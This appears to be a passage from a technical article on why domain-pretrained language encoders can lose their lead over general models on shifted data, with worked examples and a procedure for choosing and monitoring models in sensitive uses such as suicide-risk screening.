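Continued pretraining on one kind of writing can make a model worse at another. In *Cost-effective Selection of Pretraining Data*, Dai, Karimi and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with several domain models on eight tasks that use social media text and four that don't. The domain models included BioBERT and ForumBERT, which they made by continuing BERT's pretraining on five million Yelp reviews of local businesses. The table shows differences in F1, averaged over five seeds.

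| Task | Text | BioBERT minus BERT | ForumBERT minus BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about airlines | Tweets | −1.5 | +1.1 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | Tweets | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Adverse drug events | Tweets | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| Intention to get a flu vaccine | Tweets | −1.7 | +1.7 |
| Drug reactions | Medication reviews | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Features of laptops | Customer reviews | −1.8 | +0.3 |
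| Features of restaurants | Customer reviews | −2.6 | +1.8 |
| Sentiment about films | Film reviews | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| Medical problems, tests and treatments | Hospital notes | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Details of clinical trials | Papers | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| DNA, RNA and similar terms | Papers | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| Research field | Titles of papers | −0.2 | −1.2 |

BioBERT scored below BERT on seven of the eight social media tasks, and six of those losses exceed the reported variation between seeds. For the seventh loss, on adverse drug events in tweets, the two models' ranges overlap. BioBERT's one gain, on medication reviews, is too small to matter much.

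BioBERT scored below BERT even on the two tweet tasks about health. Dai and colleagues explain this kind of result using two terms from linguistics: field, the subject of a text, and tenor, the relationship between the people communicating and their purpose. A biomedical paper and a tweet about a side effect share a field but have very different tenors.

The study makes it unlikely that word splitting or too little additional training text explains the result. All the domain models started from BERT's weights and used its vocabulary, so they split words the same way. BioBERT was also trained on 18 billion additional tokens, compared with 0.6 billion for ForumBERT. Training on papers therefore seems to have weakened something in BERT that was useful for informal writing.

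Dai and colleagues' experiments show that one model can do better than another on one kind of text and worse on a different kind, so a change in the mix of texts could reverse their ranking. The experiments don't show a reversal on shifted data, because the models were fine-tuned and tested on the same dataset for each task. The gaps could be different for a model fine-tuned on papers and then used on forum posts. Domain pretraining can also help with new material from the same field. BioBERT, for example, recognised many more unfamiliar disease names than BERT.

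Dai and colleagues then tested whether a simple measure could predict which pretraining text would help. The best of those they tried was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word and short phrase occurs in two collections:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P · log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q · log(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

P and Q are the frequencies in the pretraining text and the task text. The measure is zero when P and Q are identical. Its correlation with the gain from domain pretraining had a magnitude of 0.519, so it accounted for about 27% of the variation in gains. The correlation is strong enough to help shortlist models but too weak to choose one. The 300 data points also come from only 60 model-task pairs, each repeated with five seeds.

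An evaluator can test whether pretraining text caused a reversal by continuing to pretrain both models on the same unlabelled text from the new setting, then fine-tuning them again on the original labels. If the domain model's deficit disappears, a poor match in pretraining text probably caused the reversal. In the London brain-scan study, pretraining on the hospitals' own reports nearly eliminated the differences between encoders, although the domain models had been ahead before that.

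### Vocabulary that splits unfamiliar words

A domain model pretrained from scratch has a specialised vocabulary that may fit the new texts poorly. For example, PubMedBERT's vocabulary may split slang, brand names and misspelled words into more pieces than BERT's does. The model must then represent an everyday word using fragments that rarely appeared together in its pretraining data.

In *Diagnosing Transformers*, Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) describe the sensitivity of such models to spelling mistakes as well documented, but they cite other work and don't test it themselves. They attribute the sensitivity partly to limited pretraining data, so the vocabulary may be only part of the problem.

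Splitting words into more tokens also reduces how much of a long document an encoder can read. With a 512-token limit, a model that uses 1.2 tokens per word reads about 427 words. If it needs 1.5 tokens per word on the new texts, it reads only about 341 and may miss information near the end. The evaluator can check for this by cutting every document to a number of words that both models can read in full and comparing their scores again.

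A useful first measure of word splitting is each model's number of tokens per word on the old and new texts. If vocabulary is the cause, this number should rise more for the domain model, and that model's additional errors should occur mainly in texts with heavily split words. Correcting the spelling in a sample of the new texts should then reduce how far it trails the other model.

BioBERT uses BERT's vocabulary, while PubMedBERT has its own. If both do worse than BERT on patients' messages, the likelier cause is the biomedical text they were both trained on. If only PubMedBERT does worse, its vocabulary becomes a more likely cause, though it also lacks BioBERT's general pretraining.

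### Greater separation between kinds of text

Fine-tuning fits the classifier's weights to the vectors the encoder produces for the fine-tuning texts. If the encoder maps texts from a new source to a different region, those weights may no longer give the right label the highest probability. Domain pretraining could make this worse by moving the vectors for different kinds of writing further apart.

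Kashyap, Mehnaz and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Domain Robustness of Pretrained Language Models, Layer by Layer*, measured this separation. They sampled 5,000 sentences from books, 5,000 from PubMed abstracts and 5,000 tweets, and ran them through several encoders without any fine-tuning. At each layer, they compared the vectors for books with those for abstracts or tweets. One of their measures, CORAL, is based on covariance matrices, which record how the entries of the vectors vary together:

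CORAL = ‖C₁ − C₂‖² / (4d²)

C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices for the two kinds of text, d is the number of entries in a vector, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences.

In BERT, the separation between text sources generally grew from the lower layers to the upper ones, then fell sharply at the last layer. When a clustering program sorted the vectors for books and tweets into two groups, the groups matched the true sources poorly at layer 1 (a score of 0.256 out of 1) and much better at layer 11 (0.762). RoBERTa, which has a larger and more varied pretraining corpus, separated the sources about equally at every layer. Continued pretraining on biomedical text maintained or increased RoBERTa's separation between books and abstracts.

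The result suggests a possible cause of reversals, but Kashyap and colleagues did not test whether more separated vectors lowered task accuracy. Separation can be harmless if the same direction in the vector space distinguishes the labels in both kinds of text. Greater separation is also not specific to domain models, since DistilBERT, a smaller general model trained to imitate BERT, separated the sources more than BERT did.

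A direct test is to freeze each fine-tuned encoder and retrain only its output layer on a few hundred labelled texts from the new source. If this restores the domain model's lead, its encoder still distinguishes the classes, and the old output weights were the problem. The evaluator should reset the decision thresholds first, because a poorly placed threshold can produce the same pattern. If retraining the output layer doesn't help, the encoder's vectors probably lack information needed for the task.

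### Overfitting to rare classes

Hsu and colleagues found that PubMedBERT did worse than BERT when one class was very rare. They fine-tuned five encoders of similar size on 2,907 prostate cancer pathology reports from the University of California, San Francisco. The models had to extract two grades describing how aggressive the tumour was, and two yes-or-no findings about its spread. These are F1 scores, averaged over three runs:

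| Task | Share of rarest class | BERT | BioBERT | PubMedBERT | PubMedBERT minus BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary grade | 3% | 0.858 | 0.933 | 0.770 | −0.088 |
| Secondary grade | 8% | 0.975 | 0.991 | 0.984 | +0.009 |
| Seminal vesicle invasion | 13% | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.928 | +0.020 |
| Tumour at the surgical margin | 26% | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.970 | +0.013 |

PubMedBERT trails BERT only on the task with the rarest class, probably because it memorised training reports. Hsu and colleagues used weighted sampling to compensate for the imbalance, which shows the model the same few rare reports many times. A model can then learn details of those reports that don't help it recognise others in the same class. Consistent with this, PubMedBERT's vectors separated the grades clearly in the training reports but mixed them in the test reports.

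The size of the effect is very uncertain. The scores on primary grade varied so much between runs that the standard error of the 0.088 deficit is about 0.115. About 87 reports in the collection have the rarest grade, and only about ten of them are in the test set. PubMedBERT recognised 67% of those test reports and BERT recognised all of them, a difference of about three reports.

Domain pretraining in general doesn't seem to be the problem, because BioBERT and Clinical BioBERT, which adds pretraining on hospital notes, both did better than BERT on all four tasks. Hsu and colleagues suggest that general pretraining text makes these two models more resistant to overfitting. PubMedBERT's different vocabulary could also have contributed.

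The comparison was repeated on MedNLI, where the task is to decide how two clinical sentences relate. With classes of equal size, PubMedBERT's accuracy was 0.83 and Clinical BioBERT's was 0.73. When the classes made up 67%, 30% and 3% of the data, PubMedBERT's accuracy fell to 0.71, below Clinical BioBERT's 0.76. Both models recognised only 4% of the rarest class. PubMedBERT did worse mainly on the class with a 30% share, where it recognised 34% of the examples and Clinical BioBERT recognised 62%. This supports the claim that imbalance can change the ranking, but the rarest class alone doesn't explain the change.

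None of these experiments used data from a second hospital, but a weakness on a rare class could cause a reversal there if that class were more common. Suppose a domain model is 1 point more accurate on common grades and 33 points less accurate on the rarest one. It loses its overall lead once the rarest grade makes up 1/34 of the reports, or 2.9%. At 2% the domain model leads by 0.3 points, and at 10% it trails by 2.4.

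The evaluator can check for this problem by comparing recall on the rare class in the training and test texts over several seeds. Nearly perfect recall on the training texts but poor recall on the test texts suggests memorisation. The evaluator can also fine-tune both models again on a subset with equal numbers of examples from each class. The domain model's deficit should shrink if imbalance caused it.

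### Shortcuts tied to one source

A shortcut can make a model look much better on held-out data, because the held-out texts contain the same misleading pattern as the training texts. Yu and colleagues give two examples from public datasets. In CivilComments, toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups, and in MultiNLI, negation words correlate with contradiction.

They also describe an artificial dataset that shows how relying on a shortcut can reverse a ranking. It has a true cause X, an outcome Y and a shortcut S:

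X = noise with variance E²

Y = X + noise with variance E²

S = Y + noise with variance 1

E differs between sources. S depends on Y, much as a template phrase in a hospital note might appear only after a clinician has diagnosed a drug reaction. The best prediction of Y from both variables is (X + E²S) / (1 + E²). If E is 3 in the training source, the prediction becomes 0.1X + 0.9S, so the model relies mostly on the shortcut, S. Its mean squared error in any source is then 0.01E² + 0.81, while a model that predicts Y from X alone has an error of E².

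| Mean squared error | Training source, E = 3 | New source, E = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model using the cause and the shortcut | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Model using only the cause | 9.00 | 0.25 |

The model that uses the shortcut does far better than the other model on held-out data but worse on data from the new source. Its error is slightly lower on the new source than on the held-out data, so an evaluator who looked only for a drop in its performance would miss the reversal in ranking.

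A domain model could rely more on shortcuts than a general model if its pretraining helps it recognise the templates and abbreviations of particular institutions. Published comparisons of domain and general models don't isolate this effect, so it remains a hypothesis. General models use shortcuts too, as BERT's results on sentence pairs with overlapping words show. A shortcut can reverse the ranking only if one model relies on it more than the other.

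An evaluator can test a suspected shortcut, such as a hospital's template headings, by deleting it from the training and held-out texts and fine-tuning both models again. If the domain model's held-out lead disappears, the shortcut probably produced it. The evaluator should also delete a similar amount of unrelated text in a separate run, to check whether losing any text has the same effect.

### Fine-tuning that distorts pretrained features

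Fine-tuning can also damage what a model gained from pretraining. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared ordinary fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the output layer and leaves the encoder unchanged. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Pretraining gives the encoder features that are useful for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.
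2. The new output layer starts with random weights or zeros, so its first predictions are poor.
3. Fine-tuning reduces the errors by changing the output layer and the encoder together. The encoder's features change for inputs like the training examples and change less, or not at all, for very different ones.
4. The final output weights suit the changed features of familiar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs still have features closer to the original ones, which those weights no longer fit.

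Suppose, for example, that a model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are encoder weights and v is the output weight. The correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so setting v = 2 makes the model correct on every input. But all the training examples have x₂ = 0.

Linear probing changes only v and reaches v = 2. Fine-tuning from v = 0 with very small steps changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2, ending at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. It never changes b₂, because the training error doesn't depend on b₂ when x₂ is 0.

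| Input (x₁, x₂) | Correct answer | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), like the training data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1), unlike the training data | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |

Training the output layer first prevents the problem in this example. Fine-tuning then starts from v = 2, where there is no error left to correct, so b₁ stays at 1. With real data, some error remains after the first stage, but the encoder needs to change less. Kumar and colleagues prove the benefit only for perfect pretrained features, and tested the two-stage method in experiments:

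| Average accuracy (%) | In-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| All parameters | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer first, then all parameters | 85.7 | 68.9 |

All ten shifted sets in these experiments consist of images. The shifts include moving from sketches to paintings and photographs, and from satellite images of North America to those of Africa and Europe. Linear probing beat ordinary fine-tuning on eight of the ten sets. Its lead averaged 6.9 points across all ten, but most of that came from three sets, and across the other seven it averaged only about 1.2 points. Fine-tuning did better on the two sets that most closely resembled the training data. It also did better on another shift when Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained model, as their theory predicts.

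Even with the stopping point chosen by accuracy on the shifted data, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. The direct evidence that fine-tuning distorts features is weaker. In an animal-recognition task, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images only about 13% further than those of unfamiliar ones. Training the output layer first reduced both movements to about a twentieth of their size.

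How well this carries over to text encoders is uncertain. On the pathology reports, BERT's average F1 was 0.493 with a frozen encoder and 0.924 after full fine-tuning. PubMedBERT's scores were 0.494 and 0.913. Freezing the image models lowered their in-distribution accuracy by only about 2 points. Linear probing alone would therefore be a poor choice for these reports, and its output weights might be a less useful starting point for the second stage.

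Kumar and colleagues compared training methods on the same pretrained models, so their results don't show that distortion is worse in domain models than in general ones. Hsu and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changed each encoder's representations of the pathology reports. Clinical BioBERT changed least and TNLR, a general model, changed most, with BERT, BioBERT and PubMedBERT in between. If anything, a close match between pretraining and task seems to reduce the change.

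An evaluator can test for distortion by fine-tuning both candidates twice, once in the ordinary way and once with the output layer trained first. Distortion is a likely cause if the second method removes the reversal without lowering the held-out scores much. Each candidate has the same pretraining text and vocabulary in both runs, so these can't explain the improvement on their own.

### The correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy

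Results from image models are a serious objection to expecting many reversals. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 of them and found that models with higher held-out accuracy usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other on axes stretched near 0% and 100%, the models lay close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains, was 0.996 for a reproduction of the ImageNet test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, training length or amount of training data mostly moved a model along the line. Miller and colleagues conclude that, for shifts that follow this pattern, choosing the best model on held-out data also chooses the best one on shifted data.

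Even a very strong correlation leaves room for two similar models to swap places. Suppose the shifted accuracies of many models have a standard deviation of 10 points and the line has an R² of 0.99. Individual models then deviate from the line by about 1 point (10 × √0.01), and the difference between two models deviates by about 1.4. If these deviations follow a normal distribution, the chance of a swap depends strongly on the expected gap:

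| Gap that the line predicts on shifted data | Chance that the other model is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 24% |
| 2 points | 8% |
| 5 points | 0.02% |

Miller and colleagues' conjecture allows each model to lie up to 1 percentage point from the trend relating held-out to shifted accuracy, so two models with close held-out scores can swap ranks on shifted data. Many domain models' held-out leads are small enough that a swap is plausible, such as BioBERT's 1.4 points over BERT on brain-scan reports or HateBERT's 0.6 on offensive tweets. The correlation is a good reason to prefer a model that leads by 10 points, but a weak one when the lead is only 1 point.

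Pretraining can also move a model off the line that relates held-out accuracy to shifted accuracy. Miller and colleagues show why with a simplified mathematical model in which the shift moves the data in a random direction. The two accuracies are closely related if the classifiers contain no information about that direction. Pretraining data may supply such information, which can help a model do better on shifted data than its held-out score predicts. A general model pretrained on web text could have this advantage on patients' messages. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, pretraining changed the trend for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images.

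For some shifts, accuracy on held-out data correlates only weakly with accuracy on shifted data. In the most relevant example, Miller and colleagues tested models on images of breast tissue from different hospitals. Models with about 95% accuracy on held-out images had accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. The variation remained large after they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. The result shows that a change of hospital can break the correlation, although differences in how hospitals stain and scan tissue are not the same as differences in how they write notes.

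Miller and colleagues experimented only on images and cite other researchers for similar trends in text. Some text encoders are clear exceptions. The 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds had nearly equal held-out scores, but their scores on the test of overlapping words varied by up to 50 points. The four encoders fine-tuned on pre-war Ukrainian court decisions are too few to establish a trend, but the correlation between their held-out and wartime macro-F1 is 0.67, and the model with the highest held-out score came third on the wartime cases.

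The correlation between accuracy on held-out data and accuracy on shifted data can even become negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when the training data are noisy and contain nuisance features, which are irrelevant details that a model can use to fit the noise. For example, a model can fit a wrongly labelled clinical note by associating the label with an unusual phrase in it. This may do little harm on held-out notes, where the phrase is rare, but cause many errors at a hospital where it is common. The paper's formal result applies to linear classifiers and gives conditions under which their error on shifted data must be large.

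Labelling noise is worth checking for in datasets labelled by a program, such as the Ukrainian court decisions. An evaluator can have experts correct the fine-tuning labels, then fine-tune both models on the same texts, once with the original labels and once with the corrected ones. If memorised labelling errors caused the reversal, the domain model's deficit on the shifted set should be smaller with the corrected labels.

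## Choosing a model for a sensitive use

When errors can harm people, as in screening messages for suicide risk, an institution should first reject any model that misses the institution's safety minimums on data like its own. It should then choose, from the rest, the model whose errors would do the least total harm. This may not be the model with the best average score, even on shifted data. The institution should set the minimums and decide how much weight to give each type of error before anyone sees the scores, because a person who already prefers one model can usually find a weighting that favours it.

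### A decision procedure

1. List the possible errors and the people each one harms, and agree how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case.
2. Set a minimum for every critical class and every group of people, such as finding at least 75% of the messages that express suicidal thoughts in each age group.
3. Discard any model that fails a minimum on a relevant shifted test set, however well it does elsewhere.
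4. Compare the remaining models by expected cost, using the frequency of true cases in the setting of use.
5. Confirm the choice on newly labelled local texts that played no part in choosing the model or its threshold.
6. Run the model silently on live texts, without showing its answers to the staff who handle them.
7. Monitor it after launch, under a written rule that states when to withdraw it and who decides.

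Which errors matter depends on the use. In clinical coding, a missed code can hide a complication from the next doctor, and a wrong code can add a disease to the record of a patient who never had it. In court analytics, a model that makes more errors on one court's decisions than on another's can make the first court's judges look harsher than they are.

### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

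In this invented example, 200 of 10,000 messages are true cases.

| | Domain model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data, missed cases | 20 | 30 |
| Held-out data, false alarms | 490 | 588 |
| Shifted data, missed cases | 60 | 40 |
| Shifted data, false alarms | 490 | 686 |

The domain model is better on both kinds of error on the held-out data. On the shifted data, it misses 20 more cases but raises 196 fewer false alarms. If one missed case costs as much as c false alarms, the total costs on the shifted data are:

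domain model = 60c + 490

general model = 40c + 686

The two models do equal harm when 20c = 196, where c is the harm of one missed case divided by the harm of one false alarm, so the general model is preferable only if c is greater than 9.8.

| Cost of one missed case, in false alarms | Domain model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 790 | 886 |
| 9.8 | 1,078 | 1,078 |
| 20 | 1,690 | 1,486 |
| 50 | 3,490 | 2,686 |

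The usual scores would not show this change, because the domain model still leads on the shifted data in both accuracy (94.5% against 92.7%) and macro-F1 (0.654 against 0.634). A crisis service that considers a missed case 20 times as bad as a false alarm should nevertheless use the general model.

The break-even point depends on how common true cases are. The general model finds 10 percentage points more of the true cases but wrongly flags 2 points more of the other messages. If π is the share of messages that are true cases, the models break even when missing one true case is as bad as 0.02(1 − π) / (0.10π) false alarms. That number falls to 1.8 if 10% of messages are true cases and rises to 39.8 if only 0.5% are.

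The break-even number of false alarms per missed case is also less exact than it looks. Suppose the general model finds 30 cases that the domain model misses, and the domain model finds 10 that the general model misses. The 95% interval for the difference of 20 cases is then about 8 to 32. Even if the difference in false alarms were exact, the break-even number could be anywhere from about 6 to 25. A service that considers one missed case as bad as 15 false alarms would need more true cases in its test set to choose with confidence.

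These figures also assume fixed decision thresholds. A well-calibrated model should flag a message when the expected loss from ignoring it, p · c, exceeds the expected loss from a false alarm, 1 − p. This gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + c), or 4.8% when c is 20. The evaluator should recount both models' errors at thresholds set for the agreed value of c.

To agree on c, the institution can ask clinicians and patients how many needless follow-ups they would accept to find one more case. A false alarm takes staff time, and an unwanted call or police visit can also frighten someone and discourage them from writing again. The choice of model also depends on how many messages staff can read. The general model flags 846 messages and the domain model 630, so if staff can read only 700, some of the general model's extra true cases will wait unread.

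### A strong average with a weak critical class

In the example, a minimum of 75% sensitivity (the medical term for recall) would rule out the domain model, which finds 70% of the true cases on the shifted data, but not the general model, which finds 80%. The choice would not require weighing the harms of different errors. Minimums matter most when an average hides a weakness in one group or class.

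Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, used three sizes of the general model LLaMA to mark 13 symptoms in clinical notes as present, absent or negated. They trained only the final classification layer, mostly on notes from patients with COVID-19 or its after-effects. The test patients were 23 people with an implanted nerve stimulator and six people who had undergone other major surgery. This was the models' sensitivity to suicidal ideation:

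| Model size (parameters) | Nerve-stimulation patients | Surgical patients |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 billion | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 1 billion | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The largest model's F1, weighted by how common each answer was, reached 0.99 for some symptoms. Thakkar and colleagues found no significant effect of the notes' source and concluded that the system transfers well between patient groups. But they advised against assuming that it detects psychiatric risk outside the population they tested. They also state that every model had lower sensitivity on surgical notes, but the smallest model actually did better on them.

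The fall from 1.00 to 0.80 may be due to chance. The three surgical figures are consistent with finding 8, 7 and 5 of ten notes. If there were ten, the 95% interval for 0.80 runs from about 0.44 to 0.97, and it should be wider because the notes come from at most six patients. The study therefore can't show either that the model is worse for surgical patients or that it is safe for them. A hospital needs evidence of safety before using the model, so this uncertainty is enough reason to withhold approval.

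This comparison is between different sizes of one general model, so it doesn't test whether in-distribution gains from fine-tuning reverse on shifted data. Both groups had also supplied some of the training notes, so neither was wholly new to the models.

The self-harm result is a better reason to distrust averages. The largest model's weighted F1 was 0.99, but each patient group had only two to four notes with self-harm present. If 4 of the 362 nerve-stimulation notes were positive and the rest were labeled "absent", a program that never found self-harm would score 0.98.

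A minimum sensitivity should therefore come with a required number of true cases. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 90%, a model must find all of 29 independent cases, or all but one of 46. For a minimum of 95%, the numbers are 59 and 93. If a group has too few cases for such a test, staff should keep reading all of that group's messages while the institution collects more cases.

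### Prevalence, error tolerance and resources

In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, the political scientist Shreyas Meher offers a simpler framework for choosing between a domain model and a fine-tuned general one. It has three considerations:

| Consideration | Favours a general model | Favours a domain model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of the important categories | Thousands of labelled examples | Tens or hundreds of labelled examples |
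| Tolerance of errors | Trends across many events | Accurate coding of single events, with manual checks |
| Resources | No suitable domain model exists, and building one would cost too much | A suitable domain model is already available |

Meher estimates that fine-tuning the general model cost $5 to $15, while pretraining the conflict model ConfliBERT cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and took months of expert work. This difference matters only to someone who would have to build a domain model, because fine-tuning an existing one costs about as much as fine-tuning a general model of similar size.

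A category's frequency in the training data is a useful first guide, but Meher's results include an exception. The training data had 18,575 assassinations, yet ConfliBERT's F1 on them was 0.79 and the general model's was 0.66. Kidnappings had fewer training examples and showed no such difference. Assassinations are easy to confuse with armed assaults, so similarity between categories seems to matter as well as frequency.

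For sensitive uses, the institution should first consider which errors it can tolerate. The two models correctly identified almost the same number of events overall, 32,438 and 32,173, but ConfliBERT found 98 of the 154 hijackings and the general model found 40. This difference would matter to an airline-security team, though a researcher counting attacks of all kinds could ignore it.

An imperfect classifier can measure a trend reliably only if its error rate stays constant, and a shift in the data can change that rate. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the court decisions that grant a claim before a change in the law and 70% afterwards, with no false positives. If courts grant claims at the same rate throughout, a researcher who relies on the classifier will report a fall of about 22% in that rate. Manually checking a random sample of decisions from each period would reveal the problem.

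### Options when no candidate passes

If the minimum in the worked example were 85%, neither model would pass on the shifted data. The institution would then have several options:

| Option | What it requires | When it is unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on local text | Thousands of unlabelled documents and a graphics processor | The definition of the label has changed |
| Fine-tuning on several sources | Labelled texts from each source, under one definition | The new setting resembles none of them |
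| A larger general model | More computing power, or permission to send texts to an outside company | The task depends on local labelling rules |
| Abstention with human review | Staff time for the uncertain texts | The model is confident when it is wrong |
| No deployment | An adequate existing process | Nobody currently reads the texts in time |

Continued pretraining is a sensible first attempt when labels are scarce. In the London brain-scan study, pretraining on one trust's reports also raised average performance at the other trust. Local labels can help more. When Landi and colleagues tested on New York notes, the model they had fine-tuned on New York notes far outscored their Boston model. An institution that fine-tunes on several sources should still hold one out for testing.

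A larger model does not guarantee good performance. In Thakkar and colleagues' surgical notes, moving from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters raised sensitivity to suicidal ideation only from 0.70 to 0.80. Training for the task also mattered, as their largest model had an average weighted F1 of 0.92 with it and 0.75 without it.

Meher tested six prompted general models on 2,000 conflict events. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an accuracy of 65.9%, compared with 79.7% for ConfliBERT. Gemini had the higher F1 on hijackings, 0.77 against 0.67, but the sample contained only about eight hijackings. Meher calls this a test without examples, although the prompt in the paper's appendix contains five. Newer models may do better, so an institution considering a prompted general model should test current ones.

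Abstention means referring texts with uncertain predictions to a person. In message screening, where people read everything the model flags, this is the same as lowering the threshold. Suppose 25 of the general model's 40 missed cases are among the 1,000 unflagged messages with the highest predicted probabilities. Reading those 1,000 messages as well would raise sensitivity from 80% to 92.5% and the number of messages to read from 846 to 1,846. The other 15 cases would still be missed because the model classifies them as harmless with high confidence. In clinical coding, abstention differs from lowering the threshold because high-confidence answers go straight into the record.

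The institution could also read every message that either model flags. With the overlap assumed earlier, this would find 170 of the 200 cases, or 85%, with at most 1,176 false alarms. That rate would just meet the minimum in the sample, but the estimate would be too uncertain to pass.

If none of these options works, the institution should not use the model to decide which messages people read. It might still use the model to order the queue, provided staff read every message within a safe time. Even then, it should check that staff read the messages at the end of the queue as carefully as the rest.

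### Estimating performance from unlabelled texts

Labelling takes expert time, so an evaluator may want an early estimate from unlabelled texts. One method uses agreement, the share of texts to which two models give the same answer. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that where held-out and shifted accuracy follow a line across many models, agreement between pairs of models follows nearly the same line:

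Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(held-out agreement) + b

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The evaluator estimates a and b from the first equation, which needs no labels, then uses them in the second.

For example, suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of the held-out texts and 80% of the shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 67%. The line through these points has a = 0.91 and b = −0.33. A model with 85% accuracy on the held-out texts then has an estimated accuracy of 73% on the shifted ones. A real estimate needs more pairs to check whether the points lie on a line.

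Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model tend to share mistakes, so they can agree too often on shifted data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested ways to make the copies differ. On questions about Reddit text, performance estimates based on this agreement were off by 3.5% on average when each copy began with a different random output layer. The error was 9.6% when only the order of the training data differed, and 13.9% when each copy trained on a different tenth of the data.

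For a mixed collection of language models, the accuracy estimates were off by 2% to 3% on SNLI, a sentence-pair dataset that differed from the fine-tuning data. Using the agreement rate directly as the accuracy estimate did about as well, with an error of 2.5%.

The main comparison left out shifts where agreement did not closely follow a line, including the tissue images from different hospitals, on which held-out accuracy had also failed to predict shifted accuracy. A poor fit is therefore a reason not to use the estimate, but the estimate may be wrong even when the fit is good. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which changing the balance of rare and common features should make agreement and accuracy diverge.

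Even where the method works, it has three weaknesses for sensitive uses:

- In its simple form, it can't predict a reversal. Every model gets the same rising line, so the model with the higher held-out accuracy always gets the higher estimate.
- Accuracy barely registers rare cases. In the worked example, the domain model's missed cases rise from 20 to 60, but its accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, far less than a typical estimation error.
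- Models can agree because they make the same mistake. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that without further assumptions, no statistic of the models' outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one.

Agreement can still help an evaluator decide where to label first. On cell images, *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.979 between agreement and accuracy, even though the models were badly calibrated on them.

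Another approach uses the model's own probabilities. If they are calibrated, their sum over a set of messages estimates the number of true cases in it, so:

estimated sensitivity = (sum over flagged messages) / (sum over all messages)

If the probabilities add up to 150 over the flagged messages and 50 over the rest, the estimate is 75%. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate each class separately because a single correction for all classes can leave large errors on rare ones. They report 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks, but they tested their method only on images.

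The formula fails when the model doesn't detect a new way of expressing distress. Such messages get probabilities near zero, so they add little to the estimated number of missed cases, and the performance estimate is too high. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) proposes adding evidence from a separate general model, because a model's own outputs become less reliable on shifted data. But the second model may miss the same messages. Estimates made without labels can be a reason to delay or reject a model, but they aren't enough to approve one.

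### Silent running, audits and withdrawal

A silent run shows how many alerts the model raises and whether live texts reach it in the expected format. It also produces local test data if experts label a sample that includes unflagged messages. If 2% of 500 weekly messages are true cases, collecting 59 of them would take about six weeks, even if experts labelled every message. The institution needs to decide beforehand who will respond if the model flags someone in danger whom staff have overlooked.

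If staff read only the flagged messages after launch, they can measure precision but learn almost nothing about missed cases. For example, if they confirm 160 of the general model's 846 flags, its recall could be anywhere from 1.7%, if all of the other 9,154 messages are true cases, to 100%, if none are.

Running both models narrows this range less than one might hope. Chang and Zhang use a method that biologists apply to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. If a find by one model doesn't make a find by the other less likely, then:

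cases that both models miss ≥ (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

In the worked example, this gives 10 × 30 / 130, or about 2.3 cases. The true number is 30, so the bound is correct but so far below the true number that a low value doesn't show that few cases were missed. To estimate missed cases without assumptions about the models, staff have to read a random sample of the unflagged messages.

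The service can use this audit to decide when to withdraw the model. Suppose it receives 10,000 messages a month, and staff read 1,000 unflagged ones chosen at random. While the general model misses 40 cases a month, staff should find about 4.4 of them. If the service withdraws the model whenever staff find 10 or more, it would do so by chance in about 1.5% of months. If the number of missed cases doubled, this rule would have a 37% chance of detecting the increase in any one month, and about a 75% chance within three months. A service that can't accept this delay needs a larger audit, or one that samples more heavily from messages with higher predicted probabilities and corrects for this in the estimate.

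The institution should pause the model without waiting for an audit after certain changes, such as a new message form, a new patient group or a new definition of a true case. It also needs staff who can take over the model's work, because otherwise nobody will want to pause it.

### What the law and reporting guidelines require

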